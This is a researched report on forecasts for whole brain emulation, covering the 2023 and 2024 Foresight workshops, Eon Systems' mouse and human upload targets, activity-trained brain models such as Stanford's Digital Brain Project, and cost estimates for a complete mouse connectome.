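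### The case for hurrying

On 22 and 23 May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, brought about thirty researchers to a workshop near Oxford. Anders Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, the institute's president, chaired it. According to the institute's report on the meeting, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), earlier discussions had assumed that emulation was a long way off, while guesses about AGI varied widely. By 2023 many people had come to think AGI was close and were worried about it.

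The organisers were interested in emulation because a copy of a human brain should start out with human values, whereas nobody knows how to give an AI system such values reliably. If emulations arrived in time, they could help to supervise AI systems and work on making them safe. The organisers wanted to know whether a concerted effort could make emulation possible soon enough for this.

They gave three conditions for this strategy to work. AGI must be far enough away that something else could arrive first. It must be possible to speed up emulation significantly. The effort must not create new risks or ethical problems. This last condition could be hard to meet, because discoveries about how people think might also help someone build AGI sooner.

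These conditions affect which dates people propose. If AGI is ten years away, a plan must take less than ten years to be much use against it, so a researcher who thinks emulation will take fifty has little reason to offer one. The proposals therefore show how soon optimists think emulation could be achieved, but are a poor guide to what the field as a whole expects.

The workshop recorded individual proposals and did not poll participants for an agreed emulation date. An informal survey asked them how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, and they tended to consider short timelines plausible. On emulation, one speaker discussed uploading a human within five years, while the economist Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin sometime in the next century.

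### A human upload in five years

The five-year proposal came from Aurelia Song (listed in the workshop's report as Robert McIntyre), then chief executive of Nectome, a brain preservation company. Foresight Institute's *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities* (2023) reports that Song turned to preservation after concluding that fully scanning a human brain would be extremely hard, but that storing one for later might be possible. By 2023 Song thought a team could scan a human brain, including every synapse, in a year for less than $100 million.

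Song was optimistic because of transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Transformers learn the patterns of human language from examples, and Song suggested they could also learn the "structural language of the brain". Researchers would start with simpler brains and build a "fully differentiable" pipeline. In such a pipeline, software can trace an error in the final result back through every earlier step and adjust each one, as in training an ordinary neural network.

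Schons later proposed a similar method for mice, and both versions need far more paired maps and recordings than researchers have. Song's price also looks far too low. Schons thinks $100 million might pay for a map of a mouse brain, and a human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume. Song's price also covers only the scan, and tracing the neurons afterwards would add to the cost.

Song had a professional interest in uploading being possible, because Nectome's work is worth more if somebody can eventually read the brains it can preserve. Song has since become co-founder and chief scientist of Eon Systems, which needs investors to believe that uploading can happen soon. The five years end in May 2028. By late 2026 nobody had scanned a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, let alone a human one.

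### Ten years, set by AI

David Dalrymple, then at Oxford University, gave a talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". He assumed that advanced AI was ten years away and looked for a plan for uploading that might fit into that time, so 2033 was more his deadline than his forecast.

Dalrymple preferred expansion microscopy combined with fluorescent antibodies, which attach to chosen proteins and so can show which receptors a synapse has. Machines would slice the tissue and send the slices to many microscopes working in parallel. He had already ruled out recording with "neural dust" (tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound), as well as electron microscopy with the usual stain for cell membranes.

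To learn how structure relates to behaviour, researchers would experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. They can stimulate this living tissue and see how it responds. AI would then use the results to fill in the missing numbers for a brain they had only imaged.

The imaging half of this plan has held up well. Expansion microscopy was one of the three advances that later persuaded Schons that a mouse connectome could be cheap. The other half has not been tested on anything like a whole brain, and a slice or an organoid lacks the connections to a body and to other brain regions that shape normal activity. Dalrymple acknowledged that tracing long fibres was difficult and that moving data around a model of such a densely connected organ would be a problem. He had no brain-scanning company to promote at the workshop, though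 the plan served his concern about AI.

Randal Koene of Carboncopies talked about shortening timelines too, but he spent much of his talk on what could go wrong. He argued that collecting data was not enough, because modellers also have to choose the right kind of model and find the right values for its parameters. Just 20 unknown parameters with ten plausible values each give a hundred billion billion combinations. Small errors can also build up as modellers join the parts together.

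Koene proposed starting with artificial networks that researchers had built themselves. Because they know exactly how such a network works, they can hide that information, try to reconstruct the network from a simulated scan, and compare the result with the original. They could then move on to harder cases. This would show early on whether the method works, though it looks slower than going straight to a brain. Koene and Carboncopies also benefit if people take the goal seriously, but this approach doesn't depend on any particular date.

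### Emulation would have to compete on price

Even a successful emulation might come too late to be useful. Jacob Cannell of Vast.ai, which rents out computing power, argued that emulation must cost no more than AGI. He thought the main reason to pursue emulation, apart from the hope of living on after death, was economic, because uploaded brains could work. If an AI system could do the same job for less, few employers would pay for the upload. Cannell divided the cost into scanning, imaging and running the emulation, and compared the cost of imaging with that of training an AI model.

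This comparison is less harsh than it seems, because both costs are one-off. A company could run many copies of one person, just as it runs many copies of one AI model, and in Hanson's scenario most emulations are copies of the most productive people. The running cost would matter more, since every copy adds to it. But Cannell's condition applies mainly to emulations used as workers. A government that wanted a few trustworthy emulations for safety research might accept a much higher price.

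Michael Andregg, now Eon's chief executive, spoke about the running cost and thought people overlooked how much data the parts of a simulated brain would have to exchange. Networking equipment cost about $10 per gigabit per second at the time, and he expected the hardware requirements to become easier to meet over the next five to ten years. He had a commercial interest in this problem because he then worked at Fathom Radiant, an optical computing company he had co-founded.

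Participants voted for modest projects as next steps. First place and $3,000 went to a comparison of brain imaging methods. Second place went to a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that stores a memory, emulate it, and check that the emulation still holds the memory. That group expected to spend $550,000 to $1 million and thought it might have a proof of concept within a year. Third place went to a survey of brain-computer interfaces, which are devices that read signals from a living brain or send signals to it. Another group proposed a low-fidelity mouse emulation that would learn mainly from recordings of the animal's life.

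### What a map of synapses leaves out

Some participants thought that the faster plans left out large parts of the brain. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, said that earlier speakers had not mentioned glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons. He said that they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex, contribute to the brain's computations and change their structure over time. Researchers have few models of how they do this. One working group proposed a framework that would include glial cells and other neglected kinds of signalling. It wanted $3 million for a first attempt and expected a complete model to take 50 years, ten times as long as Song proposed for a human upload.

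Barry Bentley, a bioengineer, raised the problem of signals that bypass synapses. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells the neurons don't touch. Bentley reported that in the worm, only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity have a synapse between them. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because two neurons can be active together when a third drives both, or when a signal passes between them through other cells. As more direct evidence, he reported that most receptors in the worm are on cells that have no synapse with the neurons producing the matching chemical. A standard connectome would miss these links, though Dalrymple's antibodies might reveal some of the receptors.

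The third difficulty was plasticity, the way a brain changes its connections as it learns. Song acknowledged the challenge and suggested using transformers with an unlimited "context window", the amount of past information a model can use at once. Such a model could perhaps draw on a record of everything since the upload instead of altering its synapses. Song also discussed whether memories from before and after the upload would then be different in kind. An emulation like this might be able to discuss what happened yesterday, but it would learn by a different mechanism from a brain, so it might not meet the stricter definitions of emulation.

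The neuroscientist Karl Friston has since taken the objection further, telling Wright in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that a computer could never fully simulate the human connectome because the brain's synapses are always changing. But a team copying a preserved brain needs to record the synapses at only one moment and know the rules by which they change. Nobody knows those rules well enough yet, which is a good reason to doubt a five-year plan but doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

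### The 2024 workshop in Berkeley

A year later, on 21 and 22 May 2024, some 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders met in Berkeley, California. The workshop's title now listed neurotechnology and brain-computer interfaces ahead of whole brain emulation. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes four routes to safer AI. Two are kinds of emulation, "hi-fi", which copies the brain's biology in detail, and "lo-fi", which uses partial data. The other two are raising human intelligence, through brain-computer interfaces or genetics, and building human social traits into AI.

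The wider range made sense if emulation might miss its deadline. One of the risks listed for hi-fi emulation was that it could take 5 to 20 years, longer than AGI if AGI comes soon. Yet brain-computer interfaces did not look like a quick substitute. Rao calls them expensive, slow and risky as a way of making AGI safe, and Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, forecast that transformative ones would emerge within three decades. The working groups estimated:

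| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi human emulation | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Lo-fi mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | over $1 billion | over 5 years |
| AI with human social traits | $1 million | 3 years |

Rao describes these as ballpark figures for comparing the approaches, and participants didn't all agree on them. As in 2023, nobody asked all the participants when they expected emulation. The surveys Rao reports covered obstacles to research and where new technology would help most.

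The figures are also less definite than they look. The hi-fi estimate allows about ten years to develop the methods and about five to construct the first emulation, but it is unclear whether the five years are in addition to the ten. In its summary, the hi-fi group expects data on a mouse in 2 to 5 years and on a human in 5 to 15. The lo-fi group allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model, almost three times the figure in the table.

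Andregg, Isaak Freeman and Niccolò Zanichelli are the only people listed in the hi-fi group. Freeman and Zanichelli later co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, whose estimates were less optimistic. Its suggested budget for human emulation is at least $10 billion, at least two and a half times the Berkeley estimate. On its schedule, the main effort would begin only at about the time the Berkeley group's ten years end.

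The estimates assume funding that has not arrived. Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) mentions $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology and a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation. If all the grants went to hi-fi emulation, they would take at least 400 years to add up to $2 billion. Supporters can therefore correctly argue that nobody has really tried a crash programme, but this also means that the calendar dates derived from these estimates have already started to slip.

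In 2023, participants planned to publish an updated version of the 2008 roadmap at the Berkeley workshop, but when they arrived, the group working on it estimated that it needed a few more months.

### Eon Systems' two-year mouse

In March 2026, Eon Systems planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That deadline, about March 2028, is well before Schons's optimistic date in the mid-2030s. Eon's long-term goal is to emulate a human brain.

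Eon had set the same target before, in Eon Systems' *Microscopy Specialist/Technician*, a job advertisement that was more than six months old by February 2026. It promised a "fully emulated digital twin of a mouse within the next two years", which meant August 2027 at the latest. Eon Systems' *Computational Neuroscientist* (2025), an advertisement from August 2025, mentioned only "the next decade" and gave no date for the mouse. The two-year promise was back on the company's careers page in March 2026, making the new deadline at least half a year later than the original.

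Andregg's reasons for hurrying are much the same as those given at the Oxford workshop. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) describes a future in which a few laboratories build superintelligent AI and everyone else has to hope that it shares their values. He would rather let people join in as uploads, which could run faster than a living brain and keep their own memories and relationships. Eon Systems calls a digital human "aligned by definition" in *Upload the Human*, a preview version of its homepage. But people's values can change or be harmful to begin with. At Berkeley, Maria Avramidou of Oxford University argued that emulations which copy themselves and compete could drift from their original values, depending on their environment.

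Eon's optimism also depends on its judgement that getting from a neuron's anatomy to its activity is a matter of collecting more data. The company claims 70% accuracy at predicting how neurons fire but doesn't explain how it measured this. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Philip Shiu, who leads Eon's emulation work, call the step from anatomy to activity an unsolved problem.

Early target dates help Eon attract staff and investors. Untapped Ventures, which invested in the company's $3.5 million seed round, repeated the two-year goal when it announced the deal. In the same post, it wrote that the Allen Institute and Princeton had recently completed a map of a mouse brain with about 75 million neurons, but researchers had mapped only one cubic millimetre of one. At least one of Eon's backers therefore seems to have misunderstood how much work was left. Protocol Labs, which led the round,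 had also sponsored the Berkeley workshop, and Sandberg and Hanson advise Eon. Because of these ties, Eon's date and the workshop proposals are not independent evidence that fast emulation is possible.

By late 2026 Eon's main public result was a model of a fly brain connected to a virtual body. Shiu told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine*, an investment blog's review of Eon from December 2026, still discussed only the fly. Eon has not published a mouse connectome or a mouse emulation.

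Eon's preview homepage reports that it has scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, at about one cubic millimetre a month. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would take at least 35 years. To scan one in two years, Eon would need to go almost 20 times faster, and it would have no time left to trace the neurons, build the model or test it. The company says its scanning is speeding up, and more microscopes would certainly help. But Eon also plans to make tens of thousands of hours of recordings from living brains, according to its careers page, *Join Us in Mapping the Future of Intelligence*.

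Researchers outside the company expect much slower progress. The McGovern Institute cites researchers who think that mapping a mouse brain alone will take another 10 to 15 years. Even for a fly, people still need years to check and label the traced neurons, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

### Five to ten years for people

Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist who co-founded Eon and advises it, told the technology talk show TBPN in March 2026 that "mind migration to the cloud" was 5 to 10 years away for people, or between 2031 and 2036. The figure appears in TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), a summary that misspells the company's name throughout, so his exact words may have been different. Eon was beginning to raise money at the time, and Wissner-Gross stands to gain if it succeeds.

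Wissner-Gross seems to be counting on AI to do much of the work. He believes AGI arrived in 2020 and that AI systems are already helping to improve themselves, and he describes Eon as a bet on the world that follows. If he is right about the pace, Schons's schedule could be far too slow, but the interview summary gives no timetable for the laboratory work that would remain. He also compared the fly to the first or second level of automation in cars, but driverless cars took much longer to arrive than many of their developers had promised.

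The preview of Eon's homepage went further, advertising the "first human uploads" in "year 2" at $7 million and four months per person. It did not specify when year 1 begins. Scanning a human brain in four months would require at least 250,000 times the rate given on the same page. It's unclear whether this was ever the company's official plan. The first deadline that outsiders can check is the mouse, due around March 2028, two months before Song's five-year timeline for a human ends.

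## The proposal to train a brain model on activity instead of mapping the wiring

Nearly all the plans described so far start with a map of a brain's synapses. Some researchers would instead record the activity of neurons in a living brain and train a large neural network until it reproduced the recordings and the behaviour that went with them. This activity-trained model would not be given the brain's wiring, and the researchers would accept a copy of what the brain does without a copy of its parts.

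Training on activity could be quicker because it avoids tracing and proofreading the wiring, and modellers don't have to work out what each neuron does from its shape. The training methods are close to those behind large language models, which AI companies already know how to scale up. Researchers can also start on people straight away, because some ways of recording a human brain need no surgery. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) compared this route with several others and judged that detailed biological simulations were probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. Their group included both Anton Arkhipov, who builds detailed brain models, and Andreas Tolias, who trains networks on recordings.

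### How the training works

Tolias's laboratory at Stanford built one of the best-known examples, a "digital twin" of the part of the mouse brain that handles vision. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the laboratory recorded the brain activity of mice as they watched hours of action films, then trained a network on the recordings. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) compares the twin to a flight simulator because scientists could use it to practise experiments.

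The model's main input is what the animal sees. Modellers usually add measures of behaviour, such as where the eyes point and how wide the pupils are, because the same picture can produce different activity in an alert mouse and a drowsy one. A model of a whole brain would also need the brain's recent activity as an input, since what the brain does next depends heavily on it.

The network has two parts. The larger part, the core, turns the inputs into a list of features, such as edges or movement in a certain direction, and all the animals share it. The readout is a small set of weights fitted separately to each neuron. If the core's features at time t are z₁(t), z₂(t) and so on, the predicted activity of neuron i is, in the simplest case, a weighted sum:

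r̂ᵢ(t) = wᵢ₁z₁(t) + wᵢ₂z₂(t) + …

Training adjusts the core and the weights together to make the loss as small as possible. The loss is a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the recordings. A simple version is the mean squared error:

L = (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ [rᵢ(t) − r̂ᵢ(t)]²

Here rᵢ(t) is the recorded activity of neuron i at time t, r̂ᵢ(t) is the prediction, N is the number of neurons and T is the number of moments recorded. When the recordings are spike counts, modellers often use a loss based on the Poisson distribution instead, which sums r̂ − r log r̂ over all neurons and moments. This loss penalises the same error more heavily in a neuron that rarely fires than in one that fires often. To match behaviour too, modellers can add a term that compares the model's movements with the animal's.

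They then test the model on held-out data, which are recordings not used in training. A large network can memorise its training data, so a low loss on that data is little evidence that it can predict new activity. Some held-out tests are harder than others. Predicting the response to new clips from similar films is much easier than predicting the response to an unfamiliar kind of picture. Prediction is also easier when the model receives the animal's real recent activity at every step. An emulation has to run on its own predictions, so each small error feeds into the next step.

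### How much recording it takes

Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies of visual areas in mice and macaque monkeys to see how prediction accuracy rose with recording time. They estimated that predicting 80% of the variation in a neuron's responses, excluding noise, would take about 3 hours of recording in the macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in the mouse's and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of the macaque's visual system. These are best cases, because the test pictures were generally similar to the training ones.

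Sharing the core between animals reduces the recording time needed for each new one. In one experiment, a core trained on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to do as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

But the core also limits how good the model can get. Mineault and colleagues found that this formula fitted the results closely:

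accuracy = R² × σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

R² is the best accuracy the core allows, t is the recording time, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are constants. If the core is missing something about how the brain area works, R² is below 1 and more recording from the same neuron won't raise it. Cores also improved far more slowly with extra data than readouts did, so a good core needs data from many animals.

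Mineault and colleagues concluded that good models of visual areas in mice and macaques were probably feasible with existing technology, but that extending this to humans was more speculative. They also noted that these models would be static and would combine data from several animals. A model that could learn, or a model of one individual, would probably need more data, and they found it hard to forecast how much.

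### Whether activity can stand in for wiring

The argument for skipping the map is that wiring matters only because of the activity it produces. If a network responds as the brain does in every situation, it makes no practical difference that it is wired differently. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the result would be a simulation, not an emulation. But a network that has to match the brain's inner activity as well as its behaviour is less likely to get the right answers by a completely different method.

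Nobody can record a brain in every situation. A recording, like the diary in the *State of Brain Emulation Report*'s example, holds only what came up while it was being made. A memory that the person never recalled during the sessions would leave little or no trace in the recording, although a sufficiently detailed map of the brain might contain it.

Recordings are also weak evidence about causes. A network can predict every recording without learning which neurons drive which, and then fail when someone stimulates a neuron or a drug changes the circuit. In animals, researchers can determine which neurons drive which by switching neurons on and off, but they can rarely do this in people.

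A map alone would not be enough, because the mapping route also needs recordings and good models of activity. Foresight Institute reports that at the 2023 workshop, Niccolò Zanichelli doubted that either static connectomes or recordings through brain-computer interfaces would allow a faithful reconstruction of a human brain.

### The low-fidelity mouse

Jacob Cannell, who had argued at the same workshop that emulation must compete with AGI on price, was interested in a much cheaper approach called "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". Foresight Institute (2023) also lists as interested the writer Gwern Branwen, the philosopher Robert Long, and two people identified only as Joanne and Miron (a potential funder). The group estimated that the approach would cost around $10 million and gave no schedule.

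The plan goes further than the models of visual cortex because it starts from the animal's experiences instead of its neurons. The team would record a mouse's entire life on video and audio. Software would then use a differentiable model, like the pipeline Song proposed, to infer the structure of an artificial neural network. The team would compare this virtual twin's reactions to new tasks with those of the real mouse at two years old. If this worked, the twin would have the mouse's memories because it had learned from the same life, so nobody would need to read them out of the synapses.

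Cameras and microphones would miss much of that life, since mice rely heavily on smell and on their whiskers. Many different networks could also learn to act like the same mouse. The group planned to check the twin against a connectome scan, but that requires the map that training on activity was supposed to make unnecessary. Even at Schons's optimistic price, the map would cost ten times the project's budget. The group did consider scanning only selected parts at high resolution, which would be a cheaper but less complete check.

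Recording the first two years of a mouse's life takes two years, so the project would take at least that long. In 2024, the lo-fi group at Berkeley allowed four years and at least twice the money.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced that it would try to train a model of the human brain on recordings of brain activity. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife, Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project. Stanford declined to disclose the amount.

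The team will use a 7-tesla functional MRI (fMRI) scanner and a magnetoencephalography (MEG) helmet. The scanner has a much stronger magnet than an ordinary hospital scanner and shows where the brain is active to within about a millimetre. The helmet measures the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce and can time them to the millisecond. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team considers both essential because the scanner is poor at timing and the helmet is poor at location.

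The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten series of experiments, each adding another kind of mental function. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

The team first aims to build a model that predicts how a brain will respond to a given sight, sound or task. It hopes the model will later help researchers understand brain disorders and test treatments. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, gives the example of finding where to stimulate a diseased brain to make it healthy. The team also hopes to use the model to infer the principles by which circuits are wired, which, like its other aims, doesn't require an emulation. Schons, by contrast, wants to start with the wiring and predict the activity.

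The Transmitter reported that questions about the project's usefulness and feasibility remained. One practical problem is the amount of recording. The target is about 140 hours per volunteer, which requires 54 hours of recording a week across all volunteers for five years. On 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anybody. The team will also use the scanner and the helmet one after the other, so it has to combine recordings from separate occasions, and a volunteer may react differently to a scene the second time.

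Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models can explain brain activity as well as predict it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated both questions in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Emulation doesn't strictly depend on explaining the brain, because a copy could work without anyone understanding it. The question about the body matters more, because an emulation needs at least a virtual body.

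The Stanford team's plans partly address these doubts. The team intends to work out how accuracy improves with more data and to train the model in stages. It will test the model on held-out conditions and other groups' data, and compare it with simpler models. The comparison matters most, because if a simple model predicts just as well, the large one has probably learned little about the brain. The team also plans to release its data and models freely, so outsiders should be able to repeat the tests.

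Meta funds a separate programme with almost the same name, the "Digital Brain Project". Rothschild Hospital Foundation (2026), which coordinates it, has chosen nine research groups to collect data for an open model of the human brain and is giving each $500,000. At least one of the project's collaborations will also use 7-tesla fMRI, according to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026).

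### Tens of thousands of neurons in one voxel

More basically, the instruments may not record enough detail. As Chen Institute's *eWEAR* explains, fMRI can't measure the firing of individual neurons. It tracks changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons have been using energy. Each voxel in the scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, according to Mineault and colleagues. Dividing the human brain's 86 billion neurons by its volume gives a similar figure, roughly 57,000 to 86,000 per cubic millimetre.

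If half the neurons in a voxel respond to faces and the other half to houses, the voxel will give about the same signal for both. A model can then match that signal perfectly without learning that there are two groups. More hours in the scanner would reduce the noise but would not separate the groups. The helmet can't separate them either, because the magnetic field of a single neuron is far too weak to detect outside the head.

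Mineault and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many different models fit fMRI data equally well. They thought it more feasible to train a model on macaques, whose neurons researchers can record directly, and then adjust it with non-invasive recordings from people.

The Stanford team's answer is its "super-resolution modelling hypothesis", that a model that must match the scanner's spatial detail, the helmet's timing and the volunteers' behaviour at once will also get finer details right, to a level that rivals recordings from inside the brain. This is plausible up to a point, because each extra requirement rules out some wrong models, and what the volunteer says or does next might distinguish the two groups of neurons in the example. But thousands of different arrangements of neurons could still satisfy every requirement.

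Researchers could test the hypothesis by checking whether the model predicts the activity of single neurons in patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Accurate predictions would make the case for emulating people from non-invasive recordings much stronger. A model that failed this test might still be very good at predicting scans.

### A predictor, a generic emulation or a personal one

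A useful predictor only has to be right about the responses its users care about. A doctor choosing where to stimulate a brain, for example, might need only a reliable forecast for each region. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts how the human brain responds to complex stimuli, according to the company's *Introducing TRIBE v2*. Building a useful predictor is the goal closest to what activity-trained models already do, and the one that Stanford's five-year timetable best supports.

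A generic emulation must also run without real recordings to correct it, control a body and keep learning. Pooling data from many individuals helps here, since the aim is a typical brain. But the *State of Brain Emulation Report* requires an emulation to follow an accurate map of the synapses, so a model trained only on activity would not qualify, however well it behaved. People who want emulations to help make AI safe might not mind whether the model counts as an emulation, but they would need to know that it stayed human-like in unfamiliar situations, where a model fitted to recordings is least reliable.

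A personal emulation is harder still, and the term "digital twin" can make it sound closer than it is. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the term for a personal emulation that can learn, but other people use it for much simpler models. 张 (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reports that an international team has built "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people by adjusting a set of equations until they produced signals like those in each person's resting MRI scan. Each twin has 90 brain regions, so one region represents nearly a billion neurons on average. The team used the twins to compare healthy people with people who have dementia, but the twins can't contain anyone's memories. The team hasn't yet tested whether the twins predict how a person's brain changes over time.

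The training method also captures more of what is typical than what is particular to an individual, because the core is trained on data from the whole group and only the readout is fitted to each individual. At the 2023 workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey suggested adjusting a standard "blueprint" brain to match one person's data, such as scalp electrode recordings. That could make the model's responses more like that person's, but it would not supply memories that never affected the recordings.

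The lo-fi mouse project would get around this by recording the mouse's whole life. That means about 17,500 hours for a two-year-old mouse, more than Stanford plans to collect from all its volunteers combined. A 30-year-old person would need about 263,000 hours of recording, starting at birth.

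## What a complete mouse connectome would cost

Emulating a mammal from its wiring requires a complete map of its brain, and the mouse is the first candidate. Cost estimates for the first mouse connectome range from about $100 million to about $22 billion. The forecasters broadly agree on how much image data is needed, but they differ mainly on how much proofreading people will have to do.

### From hundreds of millions to billions

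Abbott, Bock and colleagues made the public case for mapping a complete mouse connectome in *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020). They expected the first map to require about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of data and cost "hundreds of millions of dollars", and later maps to be much cheaper because the equipment would already exist. The 25 authors included many leaders of connectomics, and five of them sat on the committee that had recently recommended the project to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

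They didn't break down the price, but they listed the main obstacles: staining a whole brain evenly, slicing it without losing tissue, running enough microscopes in parallel to finish in years instead of decades, and scaling up the software. They didn't list proofreading as a main obstacle.

NIH and the US Department of Energy held five workshops on brain mapping in February and March 2021. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series*, imaging a whole mouse brain would take 5 to 10 years with the technology of the time. Participants expected it to produce about an exabyte of data. The executive summary gives no price. One suggestion for saving time was to image the whole brain at a coarser resolution and re-image unclear areas later, which is possible only if the slices survive the first round.

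The participants accepted that a highly automated map would contain errors, and that the acceptable number would depend on the map's use. Nobody knows how many errors would be acceptable for an emulation, so it is hard to say when the proofreading would be finished.

The Wellcome Trust's report of 2023 put a figure on the labour. According to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with existing technology, and would use more time and money than any other step. Schons and Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, give the costs from the same report:

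| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | about 5 years | $200–300 million |
| Aligning the images and segmentation | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

These rough figures add up to between $8 billion and $22 billion, with proofreading accounting for about 85–95%. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, also puts the cost of proofreading at $2 billion a year, which would come to $14–30 billion over 7 to 15 years. Payne's breakdown omits the cost of storing the raw images in the cloud, which would be more than $1 billion.

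Wellcome's 2023 estimate for imaging alone is close to the total that Abbott and colleagues estimated in 2020. Wellcome's total is much higher mainly because it includes the cost of proofreading.

If the steps were done one after another, the work would take 14 to 22 years. Schons gives the report's total as up to 17 years, so in the slowest case proofreading would have to start about two years into the project, while the microscopes were still running. It would also need roughly 7,000 to 14,000 people working full time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than 5,000 people worldwide work in brain emulation and overlapping fields.

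Wellcome also recommended aiming to complete the connectome in 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. It said that a full connectome would require a large cut in manual proofreading. It wanted early investment in the technology partly because the costs and dates were still so uncertain.

### Three hours a neuron, or forty

At 2,000 working hours a year, 100,000 person-years is 200 million hours, or about three hours for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. But Schons says a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

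If every neuron took 40 hours, proofreading would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million person-years, which is 14 times Wellcome's figure. Wellcome's totals imply that a person-year costs between $70,000 and $210,000, so proofreading would cost roughly $100–290 billion. Schons also gives a cost of about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would make the total $70 billion.

The two figures could both be right, because three hours is an average and 40 hours is for a large, complicated cell. If one neuron in 20 took 40 hours and the rest took one hour each, the average would be about three hours.

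Wiring length gives a rough check on the average proofreading time per mouse neuron. The NIH BRAIN Initiative workshops estimated that a fly's 100,000 neurons have about 100 metres of wiring and a mouse's 100 million have about 500 kilometres, which is about five times as much per neuron. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. If proofreading time rises in proportion to length, a mouse neuron should take around two hours, which is close to Wellcome's average.

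One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. If the rest of the brain were as densely wired, the whole brain would contain about 1,800 kilometres of axons. The average neuron would then take 9 to 13 hours, three to four and a half times as long as Wellcome's figures imply. Other regions may be less densely wired than the cortex, but with 2023 methods, three hours looks more likely to be too low than too high.

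Even at three hours per neuron, the map would be too expensive for the emulation plans described so far. Schons's optimistic budget for a complete mouse emulation is about $1 billion, and at Wellcome's prices the map alone would cost 8 to 22 times that.

### A thirtieth of a brain first

NIH chose to start with pieces of the brain. In 2023 it launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains, with eleven grants worth $150 million. According to Schons, its goals are to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. The complete map could therefore come some years after 2033. If all the imaging started after the infrastructure was built and took Wellcome's five years, it would not finish before 2038.

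The best-known project in the programme is led by Harvard and covers the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and navigation. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) gives its budget as $33 million over five years, for 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of tissue and 25,000 terabytes of data. At that rate, $2.2–3.3 million per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1–1.5 billion.

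This rate isn't a proper estimate for a whole brain, because part of the money pays for developing methods that later projects could reuse, and Google contributes computing and staff without NIH funding. But it is far below the $18–49 million per cubic millimetre that Wellcome's figures imply. The team must either expect proofreading to become much cheaper or plan to leave many neurons only partly proofread.

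### A hundred times cheaper

The lowest figure is $10 million. Payne takes it from a July 2023 post by Sam Rodriques, who runs a laboratory at the Crick Institute. According to the post's title, light microscopy offers a path to a connectome at that price "if it eliminates proofreading". Payne uses the figure as a possible cost for later maps, after somebody has paid for the microscopes and development work.

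Ten million dollars works out to 14 cents per neuron. At the lowest wage implied by Wellcome's figures, about $35 an hour, 14 cents would buy 15 seconds of a proofreader's time and leave nothing for the imaging. The price therefore makes sense only if people do almost no proofreading.

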